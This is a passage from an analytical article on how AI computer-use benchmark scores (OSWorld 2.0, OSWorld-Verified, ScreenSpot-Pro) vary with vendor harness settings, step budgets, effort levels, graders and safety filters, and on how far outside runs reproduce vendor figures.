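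Alibaba and Anthropic also each tested their own model, and the choice of harness can easily change a score by more than a point, which statistical margins don't cover. The maintainers' leaderboard listed Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026, which almost closes the gap with Qwen3.8-Max without any change to either model. The two seem about equally good at these tasks. The 6.3-point gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is better evidence of a difference, though it doesn't measure how large that difference is.

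Sites that gather scores from many places can make such comparisons worse. Wizwand's list puts GPT-5.4 first at 75% and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 at its xhigh effort level, last at 8.6%. An 8-billion-parameter open-weight model scores 52.3% on the same list. An unsuitable test harness is a more plausible explanation for GPT-5.2's low score than a real gap in ability, but the list shows all the results in one column.

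### A new benchmark and lower scores

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 70.57% on OSWorld 2.0. The two models before it had higher scores, but on an earlier, easier version of OSWorld. On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.8 scored 55.7%, according to MarkTechPost's *Meet the New Claude Opus 5*. Both OSWorld 2.0 figures almost certainly include partial credit, since the benchmark's own leaderboard shows Opus 5 completing fewer than half of the tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the model beat Fable 5's best result on OSWorld 2.0 at just over a third of the cost. Fable 5 had scored 85.0% on the earlier version, which has shorter tasks.

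Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with a partial score of 77.9% and a success rate of 41.7%. Together, these figures imply that it satisfied about 62% of the weighted checkpoints on the tasks it didn't finish. Anthropic used the benchmark's 8 August release, allowed 500 steps per task and used Opus 4.8 for the grading that needs a language model. It also modified some of the tasks and the grading, so Steel.dev warns that the result isn't directly comparable with results under the official settings.

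OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that computer use was "a particularly important part of what's new" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the new model "the world's best computer use model" and gives it a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 70.2% for Opus 5. These scores cover only what the benchmark's maintainers call the offline set, the tasks that work without internet access.

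OpenAI's table has no score for Fable 5.1, so the claim to be the world's best rests on a comparison with Anthropic's second-best published result. OpenAI had a fair reason to leave out Fable 5.1's 77.9%, which wasn't comparable. It says in a footnote that it used Claude scores obtained under the official settings, and the benchmark's creators had reproduced the one for Opus 5. But the omission doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have lost. In the same announcement, OpenAI did report testing Fable 5.1 on an internal benchmark of harmful behaviour during computer use. It ran every model in the same generic harness, and Fable 5.1 misbehaved in 9.5% of cases, compared with 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. That benchmark measures safety, so the result is weak evidence of which model completes more work.

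Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026) and Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It reports scores for both models on the offline set of OSWorld 2.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also gives scores for three other models, two of them from rivals. The next table lists these scores with the earlier ones, and all are partial scores.

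| Model | Anthropic, OSWorld 2.0 | OpenAI, OSWorld 2.0 offline set | Anthropic, OSWorld 2.1 offline set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 65.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.57% | 70.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 81.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% (modified tasks) | – | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 89.3% |

Two models have clearly different scores in different columns. GPT-6 Astra has 72.6% from OpenAI and 79.5% from Anthropic, and Fable 5.1 has 77.9% and 83.5%. The models were the same and the scores were published within a few months, so the increases of 6.9 and 5.6 points must come from differences in the benchmark version, task selection, harness or grading. Between Opus 5's 70.57% in July and Fable 5.2's 89.3% in November, the score rose by almost 19 points. If the change of test added about as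 much for Opus 5 as it did for the other two models, it accounts for roughly a third of that rise.

Comparisons within the last column are safer. Fable 5.2 scores 5.8 points higher than Fable 5.1, which it replaced after ten weeks. Opus 5.5 scores 3.7 points higher than Fable 5.1, which is consistent with Anthropic's description of Opus 5.5 as performing at Fable 5.1's level on most work.

### Who was ahead at the end of 2026?

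In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 ranks first on OSWorld 2.1 and GPT-6 Astra ranks last of five. In OpenAI's table, published ten weeks earlier, GPT-6 Astra ranked first. Both companies had an interest in the result, but each also reported rivals beating its own model on other measures. Anthropic's table has Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and OpenAI's has several Claude models ahead of GPT-6 Astra on a general index of ability. The two tables don't contradict each other on computer use, because neither of the models that Anthropic ranked above Fable 5.1 in November existed when OpenAI made its claim, and OpenAI had no comparable score for Fable 5.1.

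The evidence that Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra, by 9.8 points, is fairly good. The evidence for its 7.8-point lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is weaker, because Gemini's score appears only in Anthropic's table. Anthropic gives no source for its rivals' scores in that table, so they may come from its own harness. That could understate them, because a developer usually knows how to get the best out of its own model and has less reason to adjust a harness for someone else's.

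OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which isn't in the comparison. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.9 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and another gain of that size would put GPT-6.2 Astra within about three points of Fable 5.2. This only illustrates how quickly such a lead can disappear and is not an estimate of the new model's score.

How small a gap can OSWorld 2.0 detect? The leaderboard results for Opus 5 give a rough answer. It finished 44.33% of the tasks and averaged about 60% on the others. Suppose it had scored exactly 60% on every one of those. The standard deviation of its task scores would then be

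(1 − 0.60) × √(0.443 × 0.557) ≈ 0.20,

and the 95% margin on its average over 108 tasks would be 1.96 × 0.20 / √108, or nearly 4 points. Its actual scores on the unfinished tasks must vary, which makes the margin wider, and the offline set has fewer than 108 tasks, which makes it wider again. As with OSWorld-Verified, the margin on the difference between two models may be narrower. Still, GPT-6 Astra's lead of 2.4 points over Opus 5 in OpenAI's table is too small to rank them, and so is Fable 5.2's lead of 2.1 points over Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's.

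Anthropic generally reports each model's score at its highest available effort, while OpenAI reports the maximum at any effort, so it can test several levels and publish the best. More effort doesn't always help. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, Opus 5 finished 36.89% of tasks at high effort and 33.33% at xhigh. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to favour the tester, though usually only slightly. Anthropic was also at a disadvantage because it tested with its safeguards on. When they intervened, an older Claude took over the task, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*.

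Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 is second to Opus 5 on that leaderboard, with a success rate of 39.25% and a partial score of 69.56%. Opus 5 may have finished only one more task than Muse Spark, although the gap in success rate looks like five. Muse Spark's percentage fits 42 tasks out of 107, while Opus 5's is probably 43 out of 97. If both readings are right, most of Opus 5's lead in success rate comes from leaving eleven unscored tasks out of its total. Its eight-point lead in partial score is better evidence that it got further, although the missing tasks could affect that average too.

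### Finding the button

On ScreenSpot-Pro, the test of grounding in professional software, Anthropic reported 82.3% for Opus 4.8 without tools and 87.9% when the model could run Python. With Python, a model can crop and enlarge part of a screenshot before clicking, which probably explains much of the gain. OpenAI's table lists scores without tools of 87.3% for Fable 5, 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

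Opus 4.8 with Python scored slightly higher than the stronger Fable 5 did without it, so ranking the two models by these scores alone would put them in the wrong order. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5 by a substantial 5.4 points, but OpenAI's table has no ScreenSpot-Pro result for Opus 5 or Fable 5.1.

These scores are a poor guide to which model will finish more work. GPT-5.6 Sol was 5.4 points behind Opus 4.8 at finding items on the screen (grounding), but its partial score on OSWorld 2.0 was higher, at 65.7% against 55.7%. The ten-point gap is approximate because the two companies used different settings and OpenAI left out the online tasks. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol by 15.8 points in grounding but by only 6.9 in the long workflows. Most of those tasks require clicking in the right place, but by 2026 the leading models were losing many of their points for other reasons.

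## How much do the vendor's own test settings change the number?

Anthropic reported an OSWorld-Verified score of 78.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 at its launch in April 2026 and 82.8% in May. The model was the same, but Anthropic had changed its harness. Every vendor makes choices like this before publishing a score, and most of these choices can move the score in a predictable direction.

| Setting | How it can move the score |
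|---|---|
| Step budget | A larger budget usually raises it, because the agent runs out of steps on fewer tasks |
| Screen resolution | A sharper screenshot raises it if the model accepts images that large |
| Effort | More reasoning usually raises it, up to a point |
| Tokens per turn | A low limit can cut the model off in the middle of its reasoning and lower it |
| Tools | Zoom, batched actions and code usually raise it |
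| Choice of tasks | Leaving out tasks that break raises it, and so does repairing graders that reject correct work |
| Number of runs | Averaging several runs makes it steadier, while publishing the best run raises it |
| Crashed runs | Counting them as failures lowers it |
| Model grader | A lenient grader raises it and a strict one lowers it |
| Safety filters | Filters lower it if they stop a task or hand it to a weaker model |

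### The correction of May 2026

Anthropic explained the new score in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8. It had fixed a bug in the zoom tool that affected Claude when it also batched its actions, and had raised the limit on what Claude could write in one turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. It then retested its older models and concluded that it had been "underreporting OSWorld performance across our model families".

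| Model | First published | Corrected harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 78.5% | +6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 82.8% | +4.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 79.6% | 85.4% | +5.8 |

The 82.8% figure comes from the results table in the Opus 4.8 system card. Anthropic confirmed in its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that it had retested Mythos Preview with the same two changes and had underreported that model's score as well. Steel's *OSWorld* leaderboard cites the June card for the 85.4% and the Sonnet 5 system card for Sonnet 4.6's 78.5%.

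Anthropic didn't say how much each change contributed. The token limit matters because a model's reasoning counts towards it, and Anthropic runs these tests at maximum effort, where Claude reasons the most. If Claude reached 16,000 tokens while still reasoning, its reply would contain no action, and a harness may treat that as the end of the task. The zoom bug would have mattered most on tasks with small text or buttons.

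The correction removed between a fifth and just over a quarter of each model's failures. For example, Opus 4.7's failure rate fell from 22.0% to 17.2%. Each score averages several runs, so chance is unlikely to explain gains this large in three models.

The new harness also accounted for nearly all of the 5.4-point gap between the published scores of Opus 4.8 and its predecessor. With both models on that harness, Opus 4.8 was only 0.6 points ahead, or about two tasks out of 361. Anthropic deserves some credit for retesting the older model, because using its old score would have made the improvement look bigger.

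Correcting the scores moved Opus 4.7 from 0.7 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 4.1 points ahead. OpenAI's harness may also have had undiscovered faults, in which case the new comparison could be less fair than the old one. Mixing original and corrected scores can wrongly rank Sonnet 4.6 above Opus 4.7, since Sonnet 4.6's corrected score is higher than Opus 4.7's original one.

A similar bug affected *GDP.pdf*, a test of how well models read professional documents. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 met 72.7% of the grading criteria without tools, and said it could not reproduce the higher scores obtained by Surge AI, the benchmark's developer. In July, Anthropic found that its harness had been cutting off PDFs longer than 100 pages. After the fix, the same model scored 81.8% without tools. Its score with tools barely changed (87.6% before and 87.3% after), probably because the model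 could use them to open the complete file.

A vendor's harness can therefore understate its own model's ability, even though the vendor has reason to want a high score. But vendors are probably more likely to find errors that lower their scores, because engineers have more reason to look for a bug when a result is disappointing. So we should expect most published corrections to raise scores, as these did, even if errors in both directions were equally common.

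### How many steps are enough?

OSWorld-Verified's maintainers have run several models with budgets of 15, 50 and 100 steps. Yutori's copy of their table gives these success rates. Each rate comes from a single run, except the 100-step rate for OpenAI's computer-use-preview, which comes from two.

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
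| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |

Every model gained from the increase to 50 steps. Sonnet 4.5 gained 15.2 points, or about 55 tasks. Going from 50 to 100 steps helped Sonnet 4.5 much less and didn't help Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or computer-use-preview at all. These older models had probably either finished a task or got stuck on it by step 50.

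Sonnet 4 scored 2.5 points lower with 100 steps than with 50. Chance is a simpler explanation than the higher step limit. Where the maintainers ran a model more than once, the standard deviation between runs was usually about 0.4 to 2.2 points. If it was 1.5 for Sonnet 4, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points, so a drop of 2.5 would be unremarkable. A higher limit can lower scores, though, because the grader checks the final state of the computer. With more steps, an agent that has finished the job without realising it may carry on and spoil the result.

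The step budget also changes the measured gap between two models. Sonnet 4.5 led Sonnet 4 by 11.7 points at 15 steps, 14.2 at 50 and 21.5 at 100. The 15-step gap might matter most to someone who wants quick jobs done, and the 100-step gap might matter most to someone who leaves an agent to work alone. Comparing scores from different budgets can reverse the ranking, since Sonnet 4.5 with 15 steps scored below Sonnet 4 with 50.

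The step limit matters even more on OSWorld 2.0, where the tasks are much longer. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists partial scores of 20.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20.0% for Sonnet 4.6 with 150 steps. Steel.dev lists 49.1% and 41.5% with the default budget of 500. GPT-5.5 scored 46.7% with 150 steps and 49.5% with 500, but the share of tasks it fully completed did not increase.

At 150 steps GPT-5.5 was 26 points ahead of Opus 4.7, but at 500 the two were almost level. Most of the lead at 150 steps probably came from the tool setting, which let GPT-5.5 batch its actions while Opus 4.7 had to request them one at a time. If a batch counts as one step, as these scores suggest, an agent that clicks, types and presses Enter in a single request uses one step instead of three. Two vendors can therefore both report "500 steps" but have allowed their agents very different numbers of actions.

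Batching actions can help even when the step budget is large. In 500-step runs by the benchmark's researchers, batching raised Opus 4.8's partial score from 49.3% to 54.8% and its success rate from 18.5% to 20.6%. Opus 4.7's partial score stayed at about 49%, but its success rate rose from 13.9% to 18.2%. Each result is a single comparison on 108 tasks, so the difference between the two models' gains may be due to chance.

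### Effort

Anthropic plots OSWorld-Verified scores at every effort level from low to max against the average number of tokens the model wrote per task. Each point is the average of five runs. Readers can use such a curve to compare two models that write the same number of tokens per task, which a single best score doesn't allow. For Opus 5, Anthropic plotted OSWorld 2.0 scores against cost and reported that the model scored higher than Mythos 5 at the same cost.

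Scores often level off at the highest effort settings. On *SWE-bench Pro*, the software-repair benchmark, Opus 4.8 peaked at xhigh effort and did about as well at max. At its lowest effort, it also matched Opus 4.7's best score. A vendor that compared a new model at low effort with an old one at max could therefore accurately report no improvement.

Extra effort can also raise the partial score without raising the success rate. OSWorld 2.0 tested Sonnet 4.6 at medium and maximum effort, and Steel.dev lists both results. At maximum effort, the partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%, but the success rate fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task. With more reasoning, the model got further into tasks that it still failed to finish. A vendor that tested both levels and published the better result would have chosen maximum effort for the partial score and medium effort for the success rate.

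The effect of the effort setting depends on the token limit. A limit of 16,000 tokens per turn would rarely matter at low effort and would matter most at max effort. Before the May correction, Claude's scores could therefore have leveled off or dipped at the highest effort settings because the harness cut the model off, rather than because extra reasoning didn't help.

### Does a sharper screenshot explain better grounding?

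Anthropic runs both OSWorld tests at 1080p, the benchmark's default, so it has little choice about the screen itself. The image the model receives can still differ. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests finding items on the screen, Anthropic shrank each screenshot to the largest size the model could take, at most 1,568 pixels along either side for Mythos Preview and 2,576 for Mythos 5.

Without tools, Mythos 5 scored 87.3% and Mythos Preview scored 79.3%. When both could use Python and a cropping tool, Mythos Preview scored higher, with 93.0% to Mythos 5's 90.7%. A model that can crop the original image depends much less on the size of the first screenshot. So Mythos Preview, the older model, was probably about as good at recognising a button, and much of its eight-point deficit without tools came from receiving a blurrier picture.

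The older model receives a blurrier image unless buyers add a cropping tool, so its lower score fairly describes how it performs without one. But the score is poor evidence that Mythos 5 understands screens better.

### Which tasks, and in what condition?

Anthropic made another large revision in September, on OSWorld 2.0. Opus 5 had first scored 70.57%. For the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic retested Opus 5 on the benchmark's August release, with later repairs by the researchers and some of Anthropic's own to the task setup and grading scripts. Opus 5 now had a partial score of 75.4%. Fable 5 rose from 66.1%, the earlier figure on Steel.dev, to 72.9%.

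Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% under these conditions, 2.5 points higher than Opus 5 on the same tasks. Comparing it with Opus 5's original score would overstate the lead as 7.3 points. Anthropic says the new results replace the old ones.

Correcting a script that rejects correct work improves the test, and Anthropic reported its repairs to the benchmark's researchers. But even when every repair is justified, the repairs can favour the company that made them, because its engineers naturally read the records of tasks that their own model failed. They will find scripts that wrongly failed Claude, but they are less likely to notice scripts that wrongly passed it or wrongly failed only GPT.

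OpenAI cited a score of 70.2% for Opus 5 from a run under the official settings. This is 5.2 points below Anthropic's revised figure, but the run covered only the tasks that work offline.

OpenAI's choice of tasks also matters. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.6% at launch, according to Steel.dev, and 65.7% in OpenAI's later table, which uses the August release and only the offline tasks. Leaving out the online tasks makes practical sense because websites change and connections fail, but it favors any model for which those tasks are particularly hard.

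### Runs that count and runs that don't

Anthropic generally averages five runs on OSWorld. If the runs vary independently, this reduces the random error to 1/√5 of a single run's, or a little under half. OSWorld's maintainers usually run a model once, which gives a noisier score but doesn't bias it up or down.

Google published a partial score of 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon on the offline set of OSWorld 2.0. Steel.dev describes it as the best of three runs. On average, the best of three draws from a normal distribution lies above the mean by

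3 / (2√π) ≈ 0.85 standard deviations.

If complete runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, choosing the best run would add about 1.3 points. OpenAI publishes the highest score at any effort level, which can have the same effect. If five effort levels were equally good and OpenAI ran each once, the best score would be about 1.16 standard deviations, or 1.7 points, above the mean. Both increases are modest, but some gaps between leading models are no larger.

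Choosing the best attempt on each task separately would inflate a score far more. For example, Anthropic ran each task three times on *Toolathlon-Verified*, a set of 108 office and data tasks that agents carry out through software tools. Opus 5 succeeded on 80.6% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once on 87.0% of tasks.

Toolathlon-Verified also has a public leaderboard, where Opus 4.8 scores 76.2%. Anthropic reports 79.9%. It attributes the difference to 11 of the leaderboard's 324 runs, which the leaderboard counted as failures because they produced no record of any action. The leaderboard score corresponds to 247 successes, so excluding those 11 runs raises it to 78.9% (247 of 313). That accounts for 2.7 of the 3.7 points, and ordinary variation between runs could account for the rest.

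A crash should count as a failure if the agent caused it, for example by sending a command that froze the machine, but not if the tester's network went down. A vendor can decide which crashed runs to leave out after seeing the results, so it ought to publish how many it left out.

### Safety filters

Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0 with the safety filters that its customers get, and scored any task where a filter was triggered as zero. Anthropic acknowledges that this lowers the score. Each zero can take off up to 0.9 points, so a handful could lower the score by more than Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5.

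On Toolathlon-Verified, the filters ended four of Fable 5.1's 324 attempts, and an older Claude model did some or all of the work in 11 others. Fable 5.1 scored 77.8%, below the 80.6% of Opus 5, which had no filters in that test. If all four stopped attempts had succeeded, Fable 5.1 would have scored 79.0%, closing nearly half of the gap. That estimate doesn't include any points lost because the older model did some of the work.

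Testing with filters on gives a better estimate of what a customer will experience, while turning them off better measures the model's ability. Comparing scores from the two settings is hard to justify, although Anthropic at least marks where it has done this.

### Can Claude grade Claude?

When testing Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic replaced the researchers' model grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Claude Opus 4.8. A model may give higher scores to work that resembles its own. For example, Opus 4.8 might accept an email in Claude's usual style but mark down an equally suitable one by GPT.

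The model's yes-or-no judgements make up only 11.53% of the total score, which limits how much this could matter. If Opus 4.8 wrongly accepted an extra 5% of that part, the partial score would rise by about 0.6 points (0.05 × 11.53).

The choice of judge can affect scores more on tests that rely entirely on a judge. Anthropic notes that on *DRACO*, a benchmark of research reports, it can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the systems' ranking. A shift of that size in the judged part of OSWorld 2.0 would move the partial score by 1.2 to 2.9 points. The comparison is rough because DRACO's questions are about long reports and leave more room for disagreement.

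The success rate has no such limit, because one wrong "yes" turns a failure into a completed task if everything else in the task is correct. The bias could also go the other way, since Opus 4.8 is stronger than Sonnet 4.6 and may catch mistakes that Sonnet would miss.

Anthropic used the same grader for Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Fable 5, so any leniency towards Claude should mostly cancel out when comparing them with each other, but not with GPT-6 Astra or Gemini, whose scores come from other tests. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by having both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 grade the same finished tasks and publishing how often they disagreed.

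### What the companies disclose

The table below compares what four companies have disclosed about their OSWorld 2.0 scores. Anthropic's entries come from the Fable 5.1 system card, OpenAI's from the GPT-6 Astra announcement, and Google's and Alibaba's from the summaries on Steel.dev. "Not given" means the setting does not appear in the source.

| | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Alibaba, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
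|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial score | 77.9% | 72.6% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| Success rate | 41.7% | Not given | Not given | 19.4% |
| Benchmark release | August, with extra repairs | August | August | Not given |
| Tasks | Full set, some modified | Offline set | Offline set | Not given |
| Screen | 1080p | Not given | 1080p | Not given |
| Step budget | 500 | Not given | 500 | Not given |
| Effort | Maximum | Best of any level | Not given | Not given |
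| Runs | Average of five | Not given | Best of three | Not given |
| Batched actions | Not given | Not given | Yes | Not given |
| Grader | Claude Opus 4.8 as model grader | Not given | Official evaluator | Not given |
| Safety filters | On | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Anthropic discloses the most and also departs furthest from the official test, but readers know about the modified tasks and the different grader only because Anthropic reported them. OpenAI's announcement gives less detail, though OpenAI took more care to use comparable scores for Claude. A setting listed as "not given" is not necessarily standard. For example, none of the four entries includes the limit on tokens per turn, which Anthropic had set too low for months on the earlier benchmark.

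A vendor can also describe its own score incorrectly. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 called the model's 70.57% a "first-attempt success rate", which would mean it finished about 76 of the 108 tasks. When Anthropic retested Opus 5 for the Fable 5.1 card, it reported the model's score separately from the share of tasks completed in full, which was 39.6%.

Alibaba's strongest claim, that Qwen3.8-Max narrowly beats Fable 5 on OSWorld-Verified, has the least supporting detail. Steel's *OSWorld* leaderboard lists no step budget, effort level or number of runs for Qwen3.8-Max. For Fable 5, it lists 361 tasks, 100 steps, maximum effort and an average of five runs. Any one of the missing settings could change a score by more than the 1.1 points between the two models.

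## Do outside runs reproduce the vendors' numbers?

Anthropic and OSWorld's maintainers have both published OSWorld-Verified scores for three Claude models, and their scores for each model differ by at most 1.5 points. This is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't inflate its results on this benchmark, but weaker evidence that the results are right, because in one case both published a score about six points too low. Most vendor scores have no outside run to compare with, and the outside results for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 differ from each other.

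### What the maintainers do

XLANG Lab normally produces a "verified" result by running the developer's code on virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. A full run takes less than an hour, according to the *OSWorld* website. Because the lab supplies the tasks, the computers and the graders, a developer can't quietly drop a task or loosen a grader. But the developer still controls the prompt, the screenshot handling and the tools, because they are part of the agent's code.

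The lab publishes its results in a workbook, which Yutori copies. The workbook doesn't give the effort level, the screen resolution or the limit on tokens per turn. For some frameworks, it links to the agent's code in the benchmark's repository, where anyone can read the prompts. The links for the Claude models go to Anthropic's product pages, so the workbook doesn't show which harness the lab used.

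One column gives the standard deviation between runs. It shows 0.0 for most models because the lab ran them only once, so the 0.0 is not evidence that their scores are repeatable.

On 7 August 2026, the workbook's list of models tested without extra tools was missing many important models. It had no GPT-5 or Gemini models, and its newest OpenAI entries were o3 and computer-use-preview, both from July 2025. The lab had therefore published no check of OpenAI's 78.7% for GPT-5.5 or Alibaba's 86.1% for Qwen3.8-Max. Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 appeared only inside other companies' frameworks, if at all. Developers presumably choose whether to submit a model, and a developer that doubted its own score would have little reason to do so.

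### Models with two scores

The next table pairs vendor and maintainer results for the same or nearly the same model. The vendors' figures come from Steel, except the original 72.5% for Sonnet 4.6, which comes from Wizwand.

| Model | Vendor's score | Maintainers' score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% (September 2025; 100 steps, average of four runs) | 62.9% (October 2025; 100 steps, one run) | +1.5 |
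| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% (February 2026; original harness) | 72.1% (March 2026; 100 steps, one run) | −0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% (June 2026; 100 steps, average of five runs) | 86.0% (August 2026; 100 steps, one run) | +1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.3% (January 2026; screen actions only) | 63.3% (January 2026; 100 steps, one run) | 0.0 |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 38.1% (January 2025; original tasks, different step budget) | 30.5% (July 2025; 100 steps, two runs, later version of the model) | −7.6 |

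The three Claude pairs are the most informative. The two runs in each pair used the repaired tasks, and for Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5 they also had the same step budget. Anthropic also ran Sonnet 4.5 in the benchmark's official framework.

The tasks may still have differed slightly. According to Epoch AI, about 10% of the task instructions have changed since the July 2025 repair, and about 10% of the tasks rely on live data from the internet. Changes to websites could make those roughly 36 tasks easier, harder or impossible between one run and the next. If three of them broke, an agent that used to complete them would lose 0.8 points.

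The exact agreement for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is suspicious. Moonshot published its 63.3% on 27 January, and the workbook's 63.3% is dated 31 January and links to Moonshot's technical report. If two separate runs typically differ by a couple of points, they would complete the same number of tasks only about 5% of the time. The workbook may contain Moonshot's own run, which the rules allow if the maintainers trust the institution and inspect its records.

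OpenAI's agent is the only one whose vendor score is much higher than the maintainers' score, and those two scores also have the most differences in settings. OpenAI's 38.1% was for the agent it launched in January 2025, before the repair, while the maintainers tested the version that OpenAI offered to developers from March. With 50 steps, the gap nearly disappears. Steel lists 32.6% for the January agent, a figure from the developers of the Agent S2 framework, and the maintainers measured 31.3% for the March version.

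A larger step budget may not explain OpenAI's higher score, because the March version gained nothing when the maintainers raised its budget from 50 to 100 steps. The January agent may have made better use of extra steps, or OpenAI's own harness may have suited it better. The published settings aren't enough to tell.

### How large a gap could chance produce?

A score of 85% on 361 tasks has a standard error of about 1.9 points, which gives a 95% margin of 3.7 points. This standard error includes variation from the choice of tasks. Anthropic and the maintainers ran Fable 5 on the same tasks, so it overstates the uncertainty in comparing their scores. That comparison depends on how much the score varies when the same agent repeats the same tasks.

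The two kinds of variation are related. Suppose an agent completes task i with probability p(i), and the average of these probabilities is p. For N tasks, the total variance of its score is

p(1 − p)/N = (1/N) × average of p(i)(1 − p(i)) + (1/N) × variance of p(i) across tasks.

The first term on the right is the variation between runs, and the second comes from the choice of tasks. An agent that always passed or always failed each task would get the same score in every run, so the first term would be zero. The second term would be zero if the agent had the same chance of passing every task, and all of the variation would then be luck within the run.

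Real agents are somewhere in between. The best estimate in the maintainers' workbook comes from ten runs of Agent S3, a framework that used GPT-5. Its scores averaged 62.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The total standard error at that score is about 2.5 points. Because variances add, run-to-run variation accounts for 1.5²/2.5², or roughly a third, of the total variance.

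If the same share holds for Fable 5, one run of it has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Anthropic averaged five runs and the maintainers ran it once, so the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

1.1 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 1.2 points.

The actual difference of 1.0 points is unremarkable, as is the 1.5-point difference for Sonnet 4.5, where the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 1.7.

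These figures also show that a single outside run can miss a slightly inflated score. One run by the maintainers would reliably detect a difference only if Anthropic's score were about 2.4 points too high for Fable 5, or about 3.3 points too high for Sonnet 4.5. A vendor that published the best of three runs, which adds around 1.3 points on average, could easily pass this check.

Across the three Claude models, the maintainers' scores are on average 0.7 points higher than Anthropic's, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 1.7 points. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have overstated these scores by more than about one point on average. This calculation covers three models from one company, and it only tests whether Anthropic's code produces the scores Anthropic published.

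Using the same tasks also makes it easier to compare two models. The maintainers ran Fable 5 and Opus 5 on the same day, and Fable 5 scored 86.0% to Opus 5's 83.4%, a lead of about nine tasks. If they had tested each model on a separate random set of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points, and a 2.6-point lead would be very little evidence that Fable 5 is better.

A paired test, such as McNemar's, counts only the tasks on which the two models disagreed, so a nine-task lead can be fairly strong or quite weak evidence depending on how many there were. If they disagreed on 15 tasks, the split would be 12 to 3, and two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only 3.5% of the time. If they disagreed on 41, the split would be 25 to 16, and equally good models would produce one at least that uneven about 21% of the time. Some caution is warranted here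 because Opus 5 beat Fable 5 by 2.5 points when Anthropic tested both on OSWorld 2.0.

### When both sides share a fault

Anthropic's and the maintainers' scores were closest for Sonnet 4.6, at 72.5% and 72.1%. Two months after the maintainers' run, Anthropic found the zoom bug and the low token limit in its harness. Its corrected score was 78.5%, 6.4 points above the maintainers' result. That gap is about four times the standard deviation expected for the difference between a single run and an average of several.

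The outside run had thus confirmed a score that understated the model's ability. The simplest explanation is that the maintainers ran Anthropic's code, as their procedure would normally involve, and that it had the same faults. They may instead have used their own code with a similar token limit. Either way, the agreement showed that the result was repeatable, but not that the harness was sound.

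The maintainers probably had better code by August. When Anthropic retested the three older Claude models on its corrected harness, their scores rose by 4.8 to 6.0 points. With the old faults, we would expect Fable 5 to score around 80% in the maintainers' run, but it scored 86.0%.

The leaderboard still listed Sonnet 4.6 at 72.1% in August, next to a score for Fable 5 that was probably free of the harness faults. It puts the two models 13.9 points apart, compared with 6.5 points on Anthropic's corrected harness. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 73.1%, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus, at 73.3%, also rank above Sonnet 4.6 on the leaderboard, though both scores are well below Sonnet 4.6's corrected one. Undiscovered harness problems may have affected these models too, so it would be unfair to correct only Claude's score and treat the new ranking as final.

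Here Anthropic's own figures are the better guide to how much Claude improved, because the company retested its older model. Outside leaderboards also need to retest older models whenever a developer finds a serious fault.

### Which score belongs to Opus 5?

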